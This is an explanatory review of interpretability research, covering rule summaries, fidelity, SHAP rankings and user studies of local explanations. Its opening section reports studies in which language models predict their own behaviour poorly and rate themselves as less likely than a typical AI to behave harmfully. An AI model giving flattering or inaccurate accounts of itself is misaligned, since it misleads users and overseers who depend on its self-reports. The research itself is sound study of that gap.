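It would take less work to ask a language model where it does badly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether the answers are accurate. They measured how nine language models behaved in nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. The researchers then asked the models to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

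| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model, about AI assistants in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Model, about itself, with its own record on other cases | 0.19 |
| Another model acting as analyst, with the same record | 0.28 |
| Model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model, about AI assistants in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
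| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself was never better than asking about AI assistants in general. Models also described themselves flatteringly. Given only a description of the situation, their estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI. The frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, although the data cannot rule out a small improvement.

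Two other studies also found mismatches between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' answers to a personality questionnaire and human ratings of their behaviour. For caution, the trait on which human raters were most consistent, the correlation was slightly negative. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, a model that agreed more strongly with a statement about itself tended to act on it less.

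These results count against models' descriptions of themselves, but not against written descriptions in general. The outside analyst did better than the model when both had the same record, and report cards are also based on outside records. But the last row of the table shows that someone who knows only how other AI systems behave can already predict a good deal about a new one, so a description has to improve on that. How much it can improve depends on the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects are hard for a model is specific to that model. For following a company's policies as a customer service agent, most of the reliable variation is specific to the model.

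### Descriptions can go out of date

A description applies to the model tested and may not fit a newer one. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 failed often enough to be worth teaching, but only one for GPT-4o. A user who had learned the five and then switched to GPT-4o would have distrusted it for no reason. Training a model to describe itself does not solve this problem. Blandfort and Pawar found that the training changes the model's behaviour, so the model partly describes how it behaved before the training.

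Cabrera and colleagues reply that developers can repeat the analysis and release new descriptions with each update. People who have formed their expectations from experience also have to revise them after an update, and without a description they may learn about the change from the system's mistakes. In the review and bird tasks, people with descriptions became more accurate as they went along, which suggests that they could adapt fairly quickly.

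Researchers have since automated much of the comparison between versions. One method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) sends 1,000 real user requests to two models and has a language model list how each pair of answers differs. It then groups similar differences and turns each group into a statement that one model does something more than the other. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes statements from one set of requests and tests them on another, to keep coincidences in the first set out of the description. A list of confirmed changes is shorter than a new description of the whole model, which matters if updates arrive every few months.

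### Nobody can describe a failure they have not found

If the test data contain no example of a failure, no method can discover or teach it, as Stringham and colleagues point out. Such a gap can do harm, because descriptions may encourage people to rely on the AI wherever there is no warning. That reliance was safe in the 2023 experiment with reviews and birds because the researchers had made the AI 95% accurate everywhere else, which a real developer cannot do. GPT-4o's one qualifying weakness in school mathematics accounted for only 11.2% of its errors, so a reader who learned it perfectly and trusted GPT-4o on everything else would have accepted almost nine in ten of its errors.

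One reply is to widen the search. The 1,000 requests used to compare models came from real conversations and did not target any particular difference, so they can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Cabrera and colleagues suggest also collecting failure reports from users, which would give Ruth somewhere to send her observation about seasonal workers. Descriptions may also apply more widely as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models are more coherent across settings, so predicting their behaviour accurately takes less information about each one. A description may still miss the next failure, but it could at least state which kinds of case the developers tested, so that readers do not assume the system does well on the others.

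### Readers have to recognise the cases

A clerk who knows that a model does badly on seasonal workers can't use that knowledge without realising that a ski instructor is one. In the experiment with reviews and birds, the software displayed each warning next to the cases it concerned, so participants didn't have to recognise those cases themselves. The participants who studied descriptions of GPT-3.5 did have to, and the effect on their judgement varied greatly by subject.

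| Subject of the question | Failures and successes anticipated before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

There were only 20 questions in total, so each row depends on very few. But Stringham and colleagues found a plausible reason for the pattern. The descriptions named all but one of the subjects where people improved. Where people got worse, they seemed to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions.

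Software could do the matching, but the results so far are not encouraging. In the traffic-light task, people who had completed the onboarding scored 79.9% when the screen also showed the recommendation for each case, compared with 82.6% when it did not. On the exam questions, people who saw recommendations without any training scored about five points lower than people who saw none and took six seconds longer per question, although the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler remedy is to describe weak spots by features that anyone can check. People are unlikely to misapply "reviews of fewer than 50 words", and "applicants whose job ends within the year" would be easier to apply than "seasonal workers".

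## How short a summary can be before it misdescribes the model

A summary in terms that anyone can check is easy to apply, but it may still be wrong about the model. The bank's analyst could cut the three rules down to one: refuse people whose debt payments exceed 40% of income and approve everyone else. Every clerk would remember it, but it would be wrong about nearly all the low earners who are new in their jobs. The analyst could also write forty rules that match almost every decision, but clerks would make mistakes applying them. Supporters of rule summaries believe that some length in between usually works, while supporters of local explanations doubt this for complex models. Whether one works depends on how quickly fidelity and readers' mistakes increase as the summary gets longer.

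### How fidelity limits a reader's predictions

Two things can go wrong when someone uses a summary to predict a model's output. The summary may disagree with the model on that case, or the reader may misapply the summary. Suppose the model has only two possible outputs. Let *f* be the summary's fidelity, and let *u* be the probability that the reader applies the summary correctly. The reader's prediction is right if neither mistake happens. It is also right if both happen, since with two outputs the second mistake cancels the first. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct prediction is

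$$P(\text{correct}) = uf + (1-u)(1-f).$$

The MUSE experiments suggest a value for *u*. People who read a MUSE summary of the depression network answered 94.5% of questions about the summary correctly. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report how often that summary agreed with the network, but their tuning procedure aimed for at least 85%, so suppose that *f* is 0.85. Then

$$0.945 \times 0.85 + 0.055 \times 0.15 \approx 0.803 + 0.008 \approx 0.81.$$

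People who understood the summary almost perfectly would mispredict the network for nearly one patient in five. This is only an illustration, because the 85% is an assumption and answering a question about a summary differs somewhat from applying it to a complete patient record. Readers' mistakes may also not be independent of the summary's. They would be right 79.5% of the time if they misapplied the summary only where it matched the network, and 90.5% of the time if they misapplied it only where it was wrong, perhaps because something odd about the case made them doubt the rule.

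Whether 81% is a good result depends on how often someone would be right by ignoring the summary and always guessing the model's more common output. The bank's model approves 510 of 1,000 applicants, so a clerk who always guessed "approve" would be right 51% of the time. A clerk who applied the three rules with 94.5% reliability, and tossed a coin for the 100 applicants the rules didn't cover, would be right about 86% of the time. But many models give one output far more often than the other, so always guessing that output is right more often. The table shows the fidelity at which a reader who applies a summary with 94.5% reliability only matches someone who always guesses the more common output.

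| Share of cases with the commoner output | Fidelity at which the summary matches guessing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 95% | Not even 100% is enough |

In the last row, the reader's own mistakes outnumber the rare outputs. A fraud detector that flags one payment in a hundred would belong in that row. Always guessing "not flagged" is useless to someone who needs to know which payments the detector flags, so a study of such a model should score predictions of the rare output separately.

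The formula also helps interpret the experiment by Rawshan and colleagues, in which the decision tree had 90% fidelity. People scored 78.7% for mushrooms with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory. If their mistakes were independent of the tree's, they applied the tree correctly about 86% of the time when they could see it and only about 67% of the time from memory.

Extra fidelity helps readers less when they make more mistakes applying the summary. If they apply it correctly a fraction *u* of the time, each extra point of fidelity adds 2*u* − 1 points to their accuracy, which is about 0.7 points for people who could see the tree but only 0.35 for those who relied on memory. A longer, more faithful summary can therefore make readers' predictions less accurate if it causes more mistakes. In the MUSE example, raising fidelity from 85% to 90% would improve accuracy only if people still applied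 the longer summary correctly at least 89% of the time.

### The missing cases may be the model's mistakes

Fidelity counts all cases equally, so two summaries with the same fidelity can be wrong about very different cases. Suppose the bank's model makes 45 mistakes among the 900 applicants the rules cover, and these are the only 45 cases where it departs from the rules. In 15 of them, the model approves people with heavy debts whom the first rule would refuse, and all 15 default.

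| | Model's decision is right | Model's decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules agree with the model | 855 | 0 |
| Rules disagree with the model | 0 | 45 |

A clerk who applies these rules without error will predict 95% of the model's decisions but none of its mistakes. A manager who read the rules before approving the model would find nothing wrong, because following the rules leads to better decisions than using the model.

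The rules become more useful once the clerk can see the model's decision. A decision that contradicts them may be wrong, and in this example a clerk who sent every such file for a second opinion would catch all 45 mistakes. But this would not catch mistakes that follow the rules, like the refusals of high earners with heavy debts that Dana predicted well. An analyst who knows the right answers for some past cases can tell which kind of mistake is more common by computing fidelity separately for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong.

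Short summaries are especially likely to miss unusual cases. The algorithm that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2016 ignores combinations of conditions that hold for fewer than 1% of cases, so no group smaller than about 1,500 patients could have its own rule in their medical data. If an analyst used the algorithm to describe another model, it could not give a group below the 1% threshold its own rule, however strangely the model treated that group. Models also tend to have little training data on unusual cases, so their mistakes may well cluster there.

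### How much accuracy extra length buys

The MUSE study measured the fidelity of summaries ranging from 5 to 150 rules. MUSE and ordinary decision sets achieved the best combinations of fidelity and number of rules, ahead of decision lists and a version of LIME that used a small set of rules for each neighbourhood instead of a linear formula. MUSE also needed shorter rules. It reached about 80% fidelity to the depression network with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. Lakkaraju and colleagues found similar patterns with bail and school records and with other kinds of model.

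These results favor MUSE over its rivals but are discouraging for short summaries in general. Ten conditions are a lot to check for one rule, yet even rules that long reached only 80% fidelity. Better algorithms do help shorten summaries. In another test, the researchers picked the features that defined the regions at random, to imitate users with different interests. At equal fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than decision sets built separately for each region, and 38% fewer than decision lists built the same way.

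The 2016 study measured more directly how brevity affects accuracy. The researchers removed the two terms that reward fewer and shorter rules from the algorithm's score and ran it again on the medical records. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing scores 50 and perfect predictions score 100. The table also includes the study's results for CN2, an older method not designed to keep its rule sets short, and a random forest of 50 trees.

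| Method | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Conditions in total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set, full score | 12 | 3.2 | 38 | 61.2 |
| Decision set, no reward for brevity | 14 | 6.9 | 96 | 63.6 |
| CN2 | 38 | 9.8 | 372 | 64.8 |
| Random forest | – | – | – | 63.9 |

Without the reward for brevity, the rules used 96 conditions instead of 38 and were almost as accurate as the random forest. The longer rules therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the short ones lacked. Adding even more conditions helped much less. CN2 used almost four times as many as the longer decision set and gained only about one more point of accuracy.

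These AUC figures measure how well the rules predicted patients' real diseases, not how well they matched another model. A surrogate for a complex model could have a steeper or flatter curve. A model that had learned a few simple patterns would be easy to summarise even if the diseases were hard to predict.

A shorter summary can also leave out one of the model's outputs entirely. When the researchers removed the term that rewards having a rule for every disease, the algorithm produced 10 rules instead of 12, and none of them covered myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. AUC fell by about two points. Someone who read those 10 rules would not learn that myelofibrosis was a possible diagnosis.

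### What extra length costs readers

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied decision sets in three ways to find out which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They changed the length of the set, from 2 to 10 lines and from 2 to 5 terms in each line's output. They also changed the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules use as building blocks, and how often the features of the case in question appeared in the rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge would not affect the results.

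Participants did three tasks with the rules in view. They predicted the system's recommendation for an alien, checked whether a suggested recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the recommendation. The researchers told them to prioritize accuracy over speed.

| Change to the rules | Approximate effect on time to answer |
|---|---|
| More new concepts | Up to 20 seconds in total, about 6 per concept |
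| More lines or longer outputs | Up to 10 seconds in total, about 1 per line |
| More repetition of relevant features | A few seconds at most, not statistically significant |

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Concepts slowed readers most when the rules named them and defined them elsewhere, which added 8 to 13 seconds compared with spelling them out each time. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* also reports that names slowed readers down, but it is a longer account of the same experiments, not separate evidence.

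For an analyst at the bank, this suggests trying an extra rule before inventing a term such as "stretched borrower". A somewhat longer summary may also be worthwhile if, for example, ten lines describe the model more faithfully than five, take only a few seconds longer to read and cause no more mistakes. Lage and colleagues also question whether researchers should work so hard to stop rules from overlapping, because repetition slowed people down so little. However, their experiments did not test rules that give contradictory answers, which are much more harmful than rules that repeat a feature.

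These conclusions apply only to people who are good at this kind of logic. The researchers recruited 900 people online but kept only 367, excluding most of the others because they could not answer a short set of practice questions without error. Those excluded might well have made more mistakes as the rules grew. The experiments also stopped at 10 lines, fewer than the 12 rules of the 2016 decision set and far fewer than the largest MUSE summaries. Participants had no deadline. In pilot studies with time pressure, people preferred to guess rather than risk not answering.

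A fuller explanation can also help readers in ways that a quiz about the rules doesn't measure. Kulesza and colleagues (2013), cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, studied a recommender system and found that the completeness of an explanation mattered more to users' mental models than its accuracy, although users lost trust in the system if accuracy was too low.

### An exact formula can still be too long

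Longer summaries usually have higher fidelity, so the effects of length and fidelity are hard to separate. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separated them. Some participants saw a linear formula with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Other groups had the same two models but could not see the coefficients. The researchers constrained the two models to give the same prices for all the ordinary apartments in the test. The visible formulas were the models themselves, so their fidelity was 100% and only their length differed.

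The first experiment had 1,250 participants. All but a comparison group, which had no model, began by studying ten apartments with the model's predictions and the real prices. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, with a larger average error than people who could not see any coefficients. The average error differed by as much as $129,000 between groups, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same pattern.

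A perfectly faithful description was worse than no description, at least for people who had already seen ten examples, probably because they did not want to multiply eight numbers by eight coefficients and add up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also mention that the longer formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which may have seemed wrong to participants. Eight if-then rules might have been easier to use, since a reader can skip the ones that do not apply.

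But the short formula did not help people correct the price of the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that the models priced the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.5 million because they added a large sum for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms. People who could see the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, which was closer to the model's price than any other group's. The number of features seemed to make little difference to how well people corrected the mistake.

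A third experiment, with 999 people, did not find that seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the mistake. Its participants had estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model, so they had probably looked at each one more carefully. When they made their final estimate, the screen also showed their first one, while in the earlier experiments it showed people's guess about the model's prediction. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that guess and used only the two-feature model. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, except among those who saw the note about unusual apartments.

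These experiments support using short summaries to help people predict a model, but they suggest that a summary of any length can distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's workings until the user asks to see them, having users make their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual cases. The bank could do all three without changing its rules. The effects on people's final price estimates were small for ordinary apartments, where the groups' average errors differed by at most about $16,000. Every group with a model did better than people without one, and would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

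### What an average of local scores leaves out

The shortest global summary in common use is a ranked list of features. Software for SHAP produces one by taking each feature's score for every case, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and averaging:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

Here *φ<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of feature *j* in case *i*, and *n* is the number of cases. The features with the highest averages are at the top of the list.

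Suppose another model at the bank scores 1,000 applicants for credit cards. Owning a home adds 9 points for half of the applicants, and not owning one subtracts 9 points for the other half, so the feature's average effect, ignoring sign, is 9 points. A past bankruptcy subtracts 45 points for 100 applicants, and its absence adds 5 points for the other 900. The average is again 9, because (100 × 45 + 900 × 5) / 1,000 = 9. The list therefore ranks the two features equally. A clerk could not tell from it that bankruptcy almost decides the outcome for one applicant in ten and hardly affects the rest, or even that bankruptcy lowers the score.

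Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found the same problem in real data. They trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, then ranked its features in several ways. Capital gain (profit from selling investments) ranked third by average score but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average score (0.43, compared with 0.73) but were among the top three for 34% of people. Capital loss ranked eighth by average score but second by range (the highest score minus the lowest), because a few people had extremely large losses. A developer might want to check whether those records were errors.

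Ranking features by the full range of their scores identifies those that have a very large effect on at least one case. Excluding the top and bottom 5% of scores identifies features that matter to a sizeable group. In a model that predicted deaths from health records, red and white blood cell counts both had a wide range, but only the white cell count still ranked highly after this exclusion. The effect of the red cell count may therefore have come from a few outliers.

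Okeson and colleagues then interviewed seven developers, who first saw the usual averaged ranking and later saw all four rankings together. At first, most described the model in terms of a few top features. After seeing all four rankings, they became less certain that they understood the model, and several investigated features on which the rankings disagreed. One noticed that some patients had an implausible diastolic blood pressure of below 20. But the developers worried that comparing rankings would take too long. In earlier interviews with ten developers, including these seven, all said they used averaged rankings in their work, although some knew the problems with them.

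The study did not test whether the extra rankings helped anyone predict a model's output, and there is reason to doubt they would help much. Even four rankings do not imply an output for any particular applicant, so nobody can calculate their fidelity. The rankings are useful for deciding what to investigate next, but a clerk who wants to predict decisions needs a summary that states at least a direction and a cutoff.

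### High fidelity with the wrong features

A summary can also match almost every output and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. If two features nearly always go together, a summary can replace one with the other and lose almost no fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. In their proof, two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal. The model outputs 1 if *x*₂ is zero or more, and the summary applies the same rule to *x*₁. The two agree on every case that occurs, so no fidelity test on those cases could reveal the substitution.

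Someone who read the summary would score perfectly on a forward simulation test but fail a counterfactual one. If *x*₂ changed from 1 to −1 while *x*₁ stayed at 1, the model's output would change, but the reader would expect it to stay the same. The summary would also lose fidelity if the model were used on a population in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ differed.

Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender but ignored previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. In an earlier survey, law students had chosen race and gender as the features a bail model should most clearly avoid, and the two ignored features as the ones they most wanted it to use. Each student saw either the model's real rules or one of three summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

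| What students saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

The summaries had almost the same fidelity, so the large differences in trust must have come from the features they mentioned. The students' written reasons also referred mainly to race and gender. With 41 students in four groups, each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but this evidently did not stop the students from basing their trust on the features mentioned.

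The researchers produced these summaries deliberately by forbidding the algorithm to use certain features, but an ordinary algorithm could produce similar ones by accident. A short summary has room for only a few features, and when two are nearly interchangeable, its fidelity is almost the same whichever one the algorithm picks. An algorithm that rewards brevity could even favour the feature the model doesn't use, if that feature allowed a shorter rule. An analyst can test for this by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the summary still matches the model, much as a person does in counterfactual simulation. Some of these altered cases will be unrealistic, but only they can show which of two matching features the model uses.

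Another remedy is to let people request several short summaries. MUSE, for example, can show separately how a model treats defendants of different races. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the bail model this way, only one of them trusted it. These law students already suspected that race and gender might be a problem, but a clerk at the bank would have no particular reason to ask for a summary about seasonal workers.

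## Whether people form a correct general picture from single cases

A clerk who gets only local explanations has no summary of the model to consult. These explanations work as a general guide only if, after seeing them for some outputs, she can predict the model's outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations for those.

Researchers need to hide the explanations while people make their predictions, because the explanations could give away the answers. They also need to measure how well people predict after seeing the same cases without explanations. Someone who has watched the bank refuse twenty people with heavy debts will expect it to refuse the next one, so researchers should credit explanations only with any improvement over what people learn from the cases alone. Few studies take both precautions.

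### Anchors help people who may decline to answer

The most favourable result for local explanations comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented anchors. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of their anchors work, proposed judging explanations by their readers' coverage, precision and effort. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model, precision is how often they are right when they think so, and effort is how much work predicting takes. In their 2018 user study, anchors let people predict a model's outputs on unseen cases with higher precision and less effort than linear explanations or no explanations.

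High precision is easier to reach if people can skip the hard cases. Suppose a clerk has learned Maria's one-condition anchor and predicts decisions only for the 300 applicants with debt payments above 40% of income. She gets 285 right, a precision of 95%. A colleague who has studied LIME's formulas predicts decisions for all 1,000 applicants and gets 700 right, a precision of 70%. If the first clerk also had to predict all 1,000 and tossed a coin for the 700 she had skipped, she would get only about 635 right.

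Hase and Bansal therefore had participants predict every output, so that very narrow explanations would have no advantage. They also pointed out that no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. Still, the 2018 result matters for a clerk who can look up the cases she is unsure about, because anchors are designed to help her know when not to guess.

### With the explanations out of sight, gains were small

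Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, and they gave 2,166 responses in all. In the forward test, participants could not look back at the 16 examples or their explanations while making predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered version of a case while the explanation of the original stayed on the screen.

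Besides LIME and anchors, the study included two less common formats. A decision-boundary explanation lists small edits to a case that eventually flip the model's output. A prototype explanation shows which of a set of learned examples the case most resembles. A fifth format combined the other four. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. Before seeing them, people were right about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test.

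| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

None of the changes in the forward test was statistically significant, and three were negative. In the counterfactual test, only the gain from prototypes was significant. When Hase and Bansal pooled the two tests and looked at each kind of data separately, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points on the census records but by only 1 point on the film reviews. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

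The study was too small to rule out useful effects. The margins of error were 8 to 12 points, so LIME's true gain in the forward test could be as large as 15 points. The researchers also did not use existing methods for choosing examples that cover the model's behaviour efficiently, which might have helped LIME and anchors. Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to use it.

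One of the failures was due to the explanations rather than to memory. The model had judged a review beginning "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and the anchor for that output was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, and the model judged it negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help readers. LIME had given tiny weights to five words, including the three that changed, so its weights gave no sign that changing them would matter. After seeing explanations of some kind, participants got this item right 7 times out of 13.

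### People overrate what they have learned

People who read explanations may not notice how little they can predict. Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in 40 people guided by a moderator and 107 people who took part online. Most had little practical knowledge of AI.

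Participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest of 100 trees. Coloured shading showed the SHAP score of each feature, red for a higher risk and blue for a lower one. People could call up another 16 requests or enter an imaginary applicant and see the prediction. They then explained in writing how the AI worked, took a prediction test and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

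| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the AI | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Seeing the test results lowered people's ratings in both groups, though taking the test did not. Having to write an explanation also lowered ratings when a moderator was present. The online participants spent less time on every stage and seem to have noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw the results. A clerk at work might never get such results, particularly if she always sees the model's decision before forming her own expectation.

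The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the predicted risk of a new applicant from five ranges, and in two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85, and online participants averaged 2.66.

These test scores are low, but the test was hard. Each range covered about 20 percentage points of risk. On average, people's answers were slightly more than one range away from the correct one, compared with 1.7 ranges for guessing, so they had evidently learned something about the model. But everyone saw the SHAP scores before taking the test, so the study cannot show whether people learned from those scores, from the 16 predictions or from trying out imaginary applicants. The study is better evidence that people overestimate their understanding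 than that the explanations failed to improve it.

Six of the participants thought aloud while they explored. One looked for rules "that always apply". Another decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, but later found an applicant who contradicted this. Participants remembered fragments, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, without noticing that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some said they could not tell whether an odd case was an exception or a sign of a general pattern.

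### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) show in more detail how people form such rules. Nine people with no formal training in machine learning studied a neural network's score for Alex, an applicant for a higher credit card limit. They saw three local explanations in turn: SHAP scores, the smallest changes that would give Alex a particular higher score, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. For each explanation, the researchers asked some questions that could be answered from it and some that could not.

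People usually read the displayed information correctly. When information they needed was missing, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption that let them answer. Four people took a feature's negative score as a guide to what would happen if Alex changed that feature. One of them reasoned that features with negative scores must have low values, so Alex needed to increase those values. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important to the original score. All nine expected the trends in Alex's curves to hold for other applicants.

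The last assumption matters most for predicting new cases. A clerk who applied it to Maria's scores would expect an income of $52,000 to add 10 points for everyone, and would probably underestimate applicants with the same income but light debts.

This kind of mistake isn't limited to local explanations. In 2024, Xuan, Small and colleagues reported an online study of 200 people in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for simple, fully readable models that estimated the risk of a disease. Each explanation came with two statements, one that it showed to be true or false and one that it could not settle. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer" for each statement.

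Participants were right about 85% of the statements that a chart of two features settled, and 68% of those that a ranked list of features settled. Both formats did better than the alternatives. But on statements that the explanations left open, participants did best with explanations that gave the smallest change needed for a different outcome, and even then they were right only 39% of the time. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

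People in this study used the ranked list, a global summary, to draw unsupported conclusions about how features affected particular predictions. The models were simple and the explanations perfectly faithful, so low fidelity could not have caused the errors. People given an easily understood global summary instead of local explanations could therefore still overgeneralise, but in a different way.

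### Adding up the scores leaves little to remember

Even a reader who interprets every explanation correctly may retain little once the explanations are gone. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied this with feature scores in *CoAX*. As in their tests of decision trees and linear formulas, which people used both in view and from memory, they began by listening to people think aloud, this time 20 students.

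When the scores pointed towards one class or the other, every student settled on adding up the bars, often looking only at the longest, and choosing the class with the larger total. This method works well for the case on the screen, but students can use it without noticing which incomes or alcohol levels produced the bars. When the bars showed only how much each feature mattered, students had to work out from earlier cases which class each feature pointed towards, and their methods varied. Some looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the feature values. Others got confused and stopped using the explanations.

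The main experiment had 335 online participants and used three datasets, each with five features and two possible outputs. The models were a small neural network and two ensembles of decision trees. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted outputs for 18 cases with explanations and 18 without. A comparison group never saw explanations.

| Correct predictions | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
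|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with direction, in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Same people, nothing in view | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Scores without direction, in view | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Same people, nothing in view | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| People who never saw scores | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The contrast was clearest in the forest data, where people predicted almost every output when they could see scores with a direction, but without the scores did no better than people who had never seen any. Testing them only with the scores in view would have made them seem to understand the model very well.

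Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that practice with explanations significantly improved the predictions people later made without them, but they found a significant difference in only one of six comparisons, for scores without direction on the wine data. Still, five of the six differences favour the people who had practised with explanations, and the average gain is about 5 points. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers assigned only about one participant in seven to the comparison group, or roughly 16 people for each set of data.

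To find out what people were doing, the researchers built a computer simulation of a reader who predicts an output by recalling similar cases. A remembered case counts for more if it resembles the new one and if the reader saw it recently. Its weight is

$$S = e^{-\alpha d}\cdot \Delta t^{-\lambda},$$

where *d* is the difference between the two cases, α sets how quickly the weight falls as that difference grows, Δ*t* is the time since the reader saw the old case, and λ is the rate of forgetting. With λ at 0.5, the value the researchers used, a case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. If the older case was a refusal and the newer one an approval, a reader who remembered only those two would predict approval with a probability of two thirds. Cases that are too old drop out completely.

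Versions of the simulation that used the students' different methods closely reproduced the participants' average scores, with a correlation of 0.99. Simulated readers who forgot more also predicted worse. Forgetting is therefore a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy, but the simulation does not establish this, because the researchers built forgetting into it and took the rate from earlier psychological research. For people who had seen scores with a direction, two standard machine-learning methods matched them better than the simulation did on one of two measures of fit.

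The simulation suggests another cause. Among people who had practised with directional scores, only 32% to 65%, depending on the data, seemed to keep adding up scores from memory once the bars were gone. The rest predicted like people who had never seen an explanation, focusing on a few features that seemed to matter. They may have had little to forget because they had read answers off the bars without learning how the model produced them.

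### Teaching readers where an explanation stops

If readers overgeneralise because they don't know what an explanation leaves out, telling them might help. In the *Explanation Navigator* interviews, just giving people more information did not reliably work. People who saw all three explanations side by side often stuck with their favourite and took any apparent match with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation left many misreadings uncorrected because it never told people that their earlier reading was wrong.

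The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen contains the answer to a user's question. If it doesn't, the chatbot explains why and provides another explanation that does. They tested it with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP scores and half of whom saw the one-feature curves. Some had no chatbot, and others had a limited version that pointed out what the explanation could not show but offered no alternative. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with explanations but without the chatbot. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the table shows how often people recognised this.

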